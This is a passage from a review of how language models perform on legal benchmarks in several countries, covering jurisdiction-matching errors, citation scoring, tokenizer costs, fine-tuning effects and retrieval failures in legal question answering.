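| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 78.0% | 88.1% | 82.6% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 47.6% | 46.6% | 50.7% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 45.3% | 42.4% | 45.3% | 40.5% |
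| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 42.4% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 27.6% |

The researchers conclude that models can learn each country's rule but fail to match it to the right country. This would be a serious fault in a legal assistant, which might tell a Californian family that a parent has to approve a minor's contract, when California law would let the minor cancel it.

The scores for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't fit this explanation well. A model that swapped the Chinese and German rules would still get California right, so its scores for single jurisdictions would be much higher than its score for all three. Llama 3.3 70B's results fit that pattern, but GPT-5.6's single-jurisdiction scores are only 3 to 7 points above its score for all three. If these figures cover the same questions, GPT-5.6 got all three jurisdictions wrong in at least 42 percent of them.

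This all-or-nothing pattern could arise if the scoring program misread many replies, as happened with the Czech court labels, or if the model misinterpreted the required answer format. The whole-set format, on which GPT-5.6 scored 98.1 percent, also requires the right conclusion for each country. A model could sometimes pass it by using one country's law to rule out options, but this shortcut is unlikely to explain the whole 54-point drop.

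How the researchers selected questions also affects the scores. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) first answered each question and cited the law. A question passed only if all three agreed on the answer and their citations were consistent with the researchers' sources. Two legally trained reviewers then checked each question that passed.

This filter removes questions that divide leading models, so it probably pushed the one-country scores towards 100 percent. A score of 99.6 percent is not evidence that GPT-5.6 knows nearly all the law in these fields. The filter also makes the low matching scores harder to explain, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had agreed on every matching question that passed, yet newer versions of both got more than half of them wrong. A difference in the prompt or in how replies were processed is a more likely reason than a loss of legal knowledge.

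There is better evidence that the other models really confuse countries. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the filter, scored 11 points lower on matching questions than on one-country questions, and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost 69 points lower. How much GPT-5.6 confuses countries, if at all, is still unknown.

### Scoring the answer and the citation together

A correct conclusion is hard to rely on if the model cites the wrong law for it. *CrossLex* therefore has a joint score:

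joint score = average over all questions of (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × citation F1

Citation F1 is 1 if the model cites exactly the provisions in the answer key, and it falls with each missing or extra provision. If the key lists two provisions and the model cites two, only one of which is in the key, citation F1 is 0.5. Suppose a model answers four questions:

| Question | Answer | Citation F1 | Credit |
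|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | 1 | 0 |

Its accuracy is 75 percent, but its joint score is 1.5 / 4, or 37.5 percent.

On the one-country questions, GPT-5.6's joint score was 59.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.8's was 59.6 percent, although both models answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly. GLM-5.2 had the highest joint score, at 66.6 percent. In the matching format, the joint score fell to 16.0 percent for GPT-5.6 and 45.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

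The joint score gives no credit for a citation outside the key, even if it supports the answer. A lawyer might accept a second article or a court decision that makes the same point. It would help to have lawyers check a sample of the rejected citations, especially since three models had already cited acceptable sources for every question that passed the filter.

### How splitting words affects cost and accuracy

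A tokenizer splits text into tokens for a language model, using a vocabulary built from sample text. It usually keeps common English words whole but breaks words from languages that are rarer in the sample into several pieces.

*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared six tokenizers on translations of the same news sentences. English averaged 1.23 tokens per word, Spanish 1.46, Polish 2.25, Ukrainian 2.66 and Greek 3.09. Gemma 2's tokenizer splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four tokens, while Qwen3's splits it into nine.

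Developers usually charge by the token, and a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. At these ratios of tokens to words, 10,000 tokens hold about 8,100 words of English but only 3,800 of Ukrainian. The difference hardly matters for a tenant's two-line question, but it matters more when the prompt includes whole chapters of a legal code, because less of the law will fit.

Ovcharov's estimate that the same content costs 2.2 times as much in Ukrainian as in English is probably too high. It compares tokens per word, but Ukrainian has no words for "the" or "a", so a translation usually has fewer words than the English original. Comparing the total tokens in each text and its translation would give a better estimate.

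Token counts also vary widely between models. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports 2.43 tokens per word for Llama 4 Maverick and 3.90 for Qwen3 32B, or 1.6 times as many, on 100 Ukrainian court decisions. The UA-Legal-Bench paper mistakenly presents this ratio as the difference between Ukrainian and English.

Newer tokenizers have reduced the problem but not removed it. In Dobrovolskyi (2026), *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter*, Ukrainian needed between 68 and 121 percent more tokens per word than English with six recent tokenizers, and 220 percent more with an older one from OpenAI. The Cyrillic alphabet isn't the main cause, since Ukrainian needed only 30 percent more tokens per word when Dobrovolskyi trained a tokenizer on equal amounts of Ukrainian and English. Rewriting Ukrainian in Latin letters usually increased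 the token count, because the recent tokenizers had tokens for common Cyrillic letter sequences.

There is only weak evidence that breaking words into small pieces makes them harder for models to understand, though the idea seems plausible. Ovcharov gave seven models 347 questions on Ukrainian grammar and spelling. Models that split words into fewer tokens tended to score higher, but this could easily be due to chance (correlation −0.43, p = 0.34). In the study of court decisions, Qwen3 235B had one of the least efficient tokenizers, yet it identified outcomes more accurately than five of the other six models. Da Silva and Eicher found no conclusive link between token splitting and comprehension across languages.

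These comparisons can't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because the models and languages also differ in other ways. When a language has little training text, tokenizers tend to handle it inefficiently and models tend to have seen few examples of it. By Ovcharov's count, three large training collections contain 2.4 to 5.7 times as much Polish as Ukrainian. A fairer test would train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers.

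In the study of court decisions, Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell from 93.8 to 67.8 percent when the prompt included three solved examples, a drop that may have little to do with tokens. Ovcharov suggests that Ukrainian's many word endings make such examples confusing. But examples slightly improved how well the same model sorted Ukrainian, Polish, Russian and Czech news by topic. In a further run with the original Ukrainian instructions, the model scored only 49.1 percent on the court decisions, so the size of the drop is also uncertain.

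### What one country's dataset can represent

The Colombian benchmark is good evidence of how well models answer questions about Colombian law, but Latin America has 18 Spanish-speaking civil-law countries, according to Manrique and colleagues. A model that correctly answers questions about Colombia's 2022 conciliation law may still get Bolivia's rules on the same subject wrong. Similarly, a Saudi dataset doesn't test Moroccan law, and a mainland Chinese dataset doesn't test Taiwanese law.

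A shared legal tradition predicts scores no better. China and Germany both rely on codes, while California belongs to the common-law tradition, but models' *CrossLex* scores for China were closer to their scores for California than to those for Germany. When the question named one country, Qwen3-8B scored 94.8 percent for China, 89.6 for California and 57.1 for Germany. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.1, 85.7 and 72.7. Each figure rests on only about 77 questions, but the gaps between China and Germany are too large to be due to chance.

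The German questions may have been harder, although Llama 3.3 70B answered 96.1 percent of them correctly. Qwen and DeepSeek are Chinese models, so they may have seen more Chinese law in training. Either way, a team that tested them only on Chinese law and treated the result as a civil law score would have badly overestimated their scores on German law.

The form of a good answer can also vary between legal traditions. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey, notes that the sequence of issue, rule, application and conclusion fits common-law reasoning more naturally and may need changes for civil-law countries. Manrique and colleagues used that sequence for the reference answers to their 55 longest questions. They didn't require models to follow it, and the marking depended on content, so the choice probably did little harm. A rubric that gave marks for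 structure could penalise an answer that a Colombian court would accept.

A dataset may also cover law from outside the country where it was made. LEXam comes from a Swiss university, but many of its courses deal with international or comparative law, so a model's overall score does not reflect performance on Swiss law alone.

A dataset from one period also does not represent the same country at another time. Ovcharov tested two models on 504 Ukrainian court decisions, with equal numbers from each period and a similar balance of outcomes. Nemotron Super 3 correctly identified the outcome in 90.5 percent of decisions from 2008 to 2013 but only 61.3 percent of those since 2022. Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell from 88.1 to 66.1 percent. The language was the same, but the full-scale Russian invasion had brought new offences, changes to court procedures and many more military cases. The outcome labels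 for the later decisions may also contain more errors, and a Ukrainian lawyer could check them.

To support a general claim about legal questions in Spanish, a team would need questions from several Spanish-speaking countries, with scores from local lawyers in each.

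## Whether newer models, local models or supplied statutes close the gap

If a chatbot does badly on Norland law, its users can wait for a newer model, switch to one trained for Norland's language or law, or put the relevant statute in the prompt. Researchers have tested all three, though seldom on the same questions.

### The delay in testing

By the time scores are published, newer models have usually replaced the ones tested. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compare language models. The median model had been out for 474 days when its results appeared. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. Most of these publications were journal articles, which take longer to publish than preprints. In 2023, the median was 261 days for journal articles and 142 for preprints.

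*Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) found that the models in a typical paper were behind the best available ones even on the day of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of general capability, but only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated the test date and used models with an index score. The difference may arise because researchers who report the date also test newer models, or because the estimated dates for the other papers are too late. Only 18.4 percent of the full-text papers gave a date, so readers often can't tell how old a result is.

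Legal studies show the same delay. NitiBench, the first Thai benchmark by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, came out in February 2025 with results for versions of Claude and GPT-4o from June and August 2024. *Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning Llama 3.1 for Answering Arabic Legal Questions* (Fasha, Barham and colleagues, 2026) used a model from July 2024.

Once a benchmark exists, testing another model is quick and fairly cheap. At list prices, answering the 500 test questions of NitiBench+ with a search tool costs about $870 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $12 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, excluding grading. Finding questions, having lawyers check them and publishing the results take longer. Keeping the questions secret also slows testing, because only the benchmark's own team can test a new model.

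### What newer models do better

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested two pairs of successive models on NitiBench+, with scores out of 10.

| Setting | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 3.92 | 3.79 | 7.40 | 7.19 |
| With a search tool | 5.71 | 6.39 | 7.78 | 7.55 |
| With the court's sections | 6.19 | 6.38 | 8.04 | 7.89 |

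Without search, the newer DeepSeek model scored no higher on Thai law than the older one, but it improved more with search. The newer Claude model scored slightly lower than the older one in every setting. Each of the four models answered each question only once, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 may be due to chance.

Gains over longer periods can be much larger. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, earned 67 of 175 points on Japan's 2024 bar exam paper. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Claude Opus 5.5 earned 173 points on the same paper and 171 on the 2026 paper, on which human candidates averaged 118. The two studies may have used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 106 points. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the 2026 score, because that paper became public only in mid-2026.

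Models have improved less at other legal tasks, and some remain difficult. Claude Opus 5.5 found only 47.5 percent of the points on the graders' checklist when it reviewed Japanese contracts. In *TW-LegalBench*, GPT-5 met far more essay marking points than GPT-4o but was hardly better at citing the provisions the court had applied. On China's LexEval, GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's memorization score but barely improved on tasks such as recognising similar cases. Even a very high exam score can overstate progress. GPT-5.6 earned one on the Ukrainian exam, but it could answer about half the questions from the options alone.

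The strongest models now almost never cite sections of Thai law that don't exist. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory, and all of them existed. Nemotron 3 Nano, a much smaller model, invented 44.3 percent of the sections it cited.

A model's general ranking is only a rough guide to how well it handles a country's law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared how 13 models ranked on NitiBench+ and on a general intelligence index. The correlation was 0.67 for all 13 but only 0.19 for the eight that ranked highest on the index. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the Claude models used extended reasoning on the index but not on NitiBench+.

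### Models trained for one language or country

NitiBench+ also compares nine models that have extra training on Thai or legal text with similar models without that training. The table shows the difference in score.

| Model with extra training | Compared with | From memory | With search | With the court's sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | +0.51 | +0.83 | +0.82 |
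| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | −0.01 | −0.35 | 0.00 |
| OpenThai 2.0 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | −0.05 | −0.58 | −0.86 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | GLM 5.3 Flash | −0.17 | +0.63 | +0.59 |
| Typhoon-S 8B | Qwen3-8B | +0.57 | +0.58 | +0.20 |
| Pathumma 8B | Qwen3-8B | +0.54 | +0.50 | +0.13 |
| THaLLE 8B | Qwen3-8B | +0.01 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
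| OpenThaiGPT 8B | Qwen3-8B | −0.22 | −0.09 | −0.67 |

Only three of the nine local models scored clearly higher than their base models when answering from memory. OpenThai 2.0 Legal stopped using the search tool, whereas its base model made 2.9 searches per question. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal searched more often than its base model, but its gain over that model was almost as large when the right sections were supplied. Most of its improvement therefore seems to come from applying the law rather than finding it. All the models had the same prompt, and a prompt designed for a particular local model might raise its score.

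Larger general-purpose models scored far higher than the Thai-adapted models. With search, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.78, while the best Thai-adapted model, OpenThai 2.0 27B, scored 5.10.

Two Japanese models with 32 and 33 billion parameters did worse on Japan's bar exam than Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller general-purpose model. With the same search program, Qwen averaged 108.3 points on the 2026 exam, LLM-jp-4.1 scored 92 and Qwen3-Swallow scored 82. But both Japanese models did better than Qwen at judging single statements of law. Their long reasoning seems to have helped with single statements but used up the available space on questions with five statements. Swallow gave no readable answer to 12 percent of the exam questions.

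Andrew Shin, who built XLaw-JP-27B from Qwen3.8-27B, measured the effect of each change on bar exam scores.

| Version | 2024 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen from memory, always choosing the likeliest next token | 60 | 65 |
| Recommended settings and more room to answer | 79 | 88 |
| With search | 104 | 105 |
| With improved search, average of four runs | 111.8 | 108.3 |
| With extra training, average of four runs | 115.0 | 115.8 |
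| Most common answer from four runs | 129 | 130 |
| Pass mark | 93 | 99 |

Changing the settings added about as many points as adding search. The extra training added only three to eight points. Its exam material was 150 correct answers that Qwen itself had given to earlier exam papers, so it probably reinforced a good way of working through questions more than it taught new law. Training on 15,000 generated examples with short answers made Qwen worse, because it learned to stop reasoning.

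Locally trained models sometimes do better than general ones. On Vietnam's VLegal-Bench, CMC-AI-Legal-32B beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by almost four points on questions about the content and location of legal provisions. But on Islamic inheritance, the Arabic-focused Fanar scored below a multilingual model of similar size.

### Fine-tuning Llama on Jordanian law

Fasha and colleagues collected 3,578 articles from 18 Jordanian laws, including the civil, labour and penal codes. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the articles into about 6,000 question-answer pairs, each with the text of its article, and then reviewed the pairs. They used 80 percent of the pairs for training and the rest for testing.

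The team fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The base version only continues text, while the Instruct version was also trained to follow instructions. To save memory, they stored the models' parameters in compressed form and trained a small set of added parameters. Training took one pass through the data on a single graphics processor.

The team scored the replies with ROUGE and BLEU, another measure of shared wording. ROUGE-1 looks at single words and ROUGE-2 at pairs.

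| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.058 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 base, fine-tuned | 0.290 | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, fine-tuned | 0.270 | 0.063 | 0.005 |

Fasha and colleagues write that fine-tuning improved both models' BLEU and ROUGE scores, but the Instruct model's ROUGE scores fell. The ROUGE scores are also surprisingly low given the BLEU scores, since replies that share many phrases with the reference must also share many words with it. One widely used ROUGE program ignores Arabic letters by default. If the team used it, their ROUGE scores would depend on little more than digits, such as those in article numbers.

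Much of the BLEU gain probably reflects answer style. To a question about when a court accepts a request to remove a judge, the base model responded in English and only described the question. After fine-tuning, it gave a short, correct answer in Arabic. The model had learned to answer in the expected language and length, but that isn't evidence that it had learned more Jordanian law.

The four published examples give mixed evidence that fine-tuning improves legal answers. Judged against the reference answers, each fine-tuned model got about two of the four fully right, and each untuned model about one. When asked what a court may still do while a case is suspended, the untuned base model correctly mentioned detention and release, but its fine-tuned version gave a different rule. Only the fine-tuned Instruct model gave both conditions for a pardon in cases involving public money, which are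 reporting the crime before it is discovered and returning the money.

The models probably had the relevant article in the prompt. One question asks about the court's role "under article 34" without naming the law, so nobody could answer it reliably without seeing the article. If so, the test measures how well a model reads an article rather than what it remembers. With 6,000 questions from 3,578 articles, many test questions probably share an article with a training question. To show whether the models had learned anything more general, Jordanian lawyers would need to mark their answers about articles left out of the training data.

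### Separating answer style from legal knowledge

Mahadi and colleagues measured how much of a fine-tuning gain came from format alone. They trained six small models on Bangladeshi law and required answers in the form "FINAL ANSWER: (B)". Before training, Qwen3.5-2B followed this format in only 5.8 percent of its replies. They scored the same 398 exam items in three ways:

| Scoring method | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
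|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the exact format | 4.0% | 54.0% | 50.0 |
| Search the reply for an answer letter | 33.2% | 54.0% | 20.9 |
| Compare the model's scores for the letters A to D | 51.0% | 54.0% | 3.0 |

The last method doesn't depend on the format, so only about three of the 50 points could reflect better choices. Gemma-4-E2B gained 10.1 points under the strictest method but lost 2.5 when format didn't count.

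The researchers also tested whether training made models rely more on the law in the prompt, using this calculation:

(trained score with law − trained score without) − (original score with law − original score without)

For Qwen3.5-2B, this is (78.4 − 60.0) − (76.7 − 57.3), or −1.0 points. The results for the six models ranged from −1.8 to 5.1 points, and none clearly differed from zero.

The problem also affects written answers. *From Query to Counsel* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Chinese legal advice system on about 39,000 questions, each with a good answer and a subtly flawed one. The system beat GPT-4o and several legal models on most measures, many of which compare wording with a reference answer. Its final step rewrites each reply in a professional style, which may explain part of its lead. ALARB's tuned model may also have gained from learning how Saudi courts word their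 verdicts.

### Putting the law in the prompt

Several studies each tested a model from memory, with search, and with the correct provisions in the prompt. The NitiBench scores measure coverage, which is how much of the reference answer a reply contains, as rated by a model judge.

| Questions | Model | From memory | With search | With the correct law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NitiBench, general Thai law | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3 of 100 | 89.7 | 93.4 |
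| NitiBench, Thai tax rulings | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 of 100 | 51 | 52 |
| NitiBench+, Thai court decisions | Qwen3.8 27B | 3.18 of 10 | 5.48 | 6.04 |
| Statements on Japan's Civil Code | Qwen3.8-27B system | 64.8% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Specialised Japanese statutes | Qwen3.8-27B system | 58.0% | 77.0% | 93.6% |

Most of NitiBench's general questions depend on a single section of law, and models answer nearly all of them correctly when given that section. The 50 tax questions require applying several sections to a taxpayer's situation, and giving models the correct law barely improved their answers. Newer models may do better on the tax questions.

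Gemini 1.5 Pro, given all 35 Thai financial laws at once (about 1.2 million tokens), scored 83.2 on a sample of the general questions, compared with 90.1 for Claude with search. Because the models differed, the prompt's length may not be the only cause of the lower score.

In the Bangladeshi study, five of the six small models gained 14.7 to 19.3 points when the prompt included the governing section. The gains were similar in Bangla and English, so these models could use statutes in the lower-resource language too.

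Real bar exam questions were much harder. A question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all four option orders. With search, Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 9.5 to 28.6 percent in Bangla and from 28.1 to 50.8 percent in English. The official answers don't identify which section of the law governs each question, so the remaining errors could come from either the search or the model.

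### Search in Nepal and an assistant in Bangladesh

In the Nepali study by Wagle and colleagues, keyword search over short passages ranked the right decision first for 91 percent of the 100 questions. Multilingual E5 large, the best program that compares texts by meaning, did so for 75 percent. Keyword search over whole decisions reached 88 percent and was more than ten times faster than the passage search, so the team used it for the next step.

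OpenAI's o3 then read the top decision from the search method that scored 88 percent, not the one that scored 91 percent, and either answered or declined. It answered 92 questions. People judged 84 percent of the answers truthful, and a Gemini model judged 85 percent truthful.

Wagle and colleagues report that o3 fabricated no answers, but the Gemini judge rated only 74 percent of its answers as fully supported by the decision. Even if all eight of o3's refusals were among the rest, about 18 answers contained something the judge did not find in the text.

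The questions help explain why keyword search did so well. Seventy-nine of them ask for facts, and some repeat the judgment's wording. One names a school principal, mentions the school's stamp and asks on whose behalf the court found that a contract had been made. Keyword search can find the decision from the name alone.

NitiBench's general questions gave the opposite result. Keyword search ranked the right section first for 48 percent of them, while BGE-M3, which compares texts by meaning, did so for 70 percent. The best search method for one country's questions may not be the best for another's.

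*Mina* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal assistant for Bangladesh that combines search with translation, reasoning and document-drafting tools. Law teachers from Bangladeshi universities assessed it on the 2022 and 2023 Bar Council examinations. It scored 75 to 80 percent on the multiple-choice, written and simulated oral parts, matching or beating the average human result. The researchers estimate that it costs 0.1 to 0.6 percent as much as a lawyer.

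Mina's result is good evidence that a complete system can do well on Bangladeshi exams. But Mahadi and colleagues report that its best multiple-choice versions combined a proprietary model with search or other tools. The score therefore doesn't show how much the tools added. Some of the questions may also have been in the model's training data.

### How retrieval fails

Search often returns a passage on the right topic that doesn't answer the question. One NitiBench question asks whether someone can guarantee another guarantor's obligations. Section 682 of Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code allows it, but the search returned section 680, which defines a guarantor.

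Sometimes the right section doesn't contain the words that would identify it. Section 933 covers what happens when someone accepts a bill of exchange without writing the date, but it never uses the term "bill of exchange" because earlier sections make the subject clear. Search found Section 933 when the program kept it together with the previous section.

The answer may also depend on a rule elsewhere. Suppose section 12 of Norland's Tenancy Act gives tenants 15 days to contest an eviction, but section 31 pauses the period while a tenant is in hospital. A search for "time to contest an eviction" may find only section 12. The model then reads the section correctly but gives a hospitalised tenant the wrong deadline.

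Thai securities law also splits rules between sections. Section 186 of the Securities and Exchange Act lets the regulator issue certain orders, while section 291 sets the penalty for disobeying some of them. When a question asks about the penalty, the search can return section 186 without section 291. Very general rules are also easy to miss. Six tax questions needed section 77/2 of the Revenue Code, which makes sales, services and imports subject to value-added tax, and the search missed it every time.

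On the tax questions, following the references between sections raised the share of relevant sections found from 49.9 to 60.2 percent. But GPT-4o's coverage fell from 50 to 45, while that of the Thai model Typhoon 2 70B rose from 42 to 54. Fifty questions are too few to establish whether the extra text helps.

A model can also fail to cite a relevant passage it has been given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited only 69 percent of the sections relevant to the tax questions, even when it was given all of them. Search results can make a model less likely to cite sections it could cite from memory. Working from memory, Claude correctly cited 26 tax sections that the search had missed. When it had search results, it cited only five sections from outside them, including any incorrect citations.

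On NitiBench+, 27 of the 33 models did better when given the search tool and six did worse. Four of those six never used the tool, and another used it for only about one question in three.

### What remains when the law is supplied

On NitiBench+, the choice of model matters more than access to the law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory, while no open-weight model scored above 6.39 even with search. When the prompt included the sections of law the court used, the proprietary models matched the court's verdict in 72 to 92 percent of their answers and the open-weight models in 39 to 79 percent.

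For the strongest models, better search would now add little on this test. Supplying the correct sections instead of a search tool raised Claude Fable 5.1's score by 0.26 points, still 1.96 short of full marks. Qwen3.8 27B gained about 0.6 points and remained almost 4 short. The remaining gaps come mainly from difficulty applying the law, though strict marking may also contribute. Testing Thai lawyers on the same questions would show how much of each gap a model could be expected to close.

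Where questions only require looking up a rule, as with the specialised Japanese statutes and the Nepali decisions, a better search program would probably help more than a better model. On the Japanese statutes, supplying the correct articles instead of relying on search raised the score by almost 17 points and left errors of only about 6 points. In Nepal, the search returned the wrong decision for 12 questions and the judge rejected 15 answers, which suggests that o3 was usually right when it had the right decision.

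Missing texts matter too, but they don't explain every weak result. On Japan's patent attorney exam, XLaw-JP-27B answered 9 of 20 treaty questions correctly, although the collection it searched contained no treaties. It did worse on patents and utility models, with 12 of 40 correct, even though it could search the statutes. Shin suspects that the search found the right statute but not the right provision.

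XLaw-JP-27B earned 87 percent of the bar exam's civil-law points but only 49 percent of those in constitutional law. Many of the constitutional questions depend on court decisions, and the collection XLaw-JP-27B searches had only about 31,000 case summaries, compared with 392,000 articles of legislation. In Taiwan, constitutional law was among the best fields for nearly every model, so the Japanese result is weak evidence that the subject is hard for models in general. Testing XLaw-JP-27B with the relevant decisions supplied would show how much of the weakness comes from its search collection.
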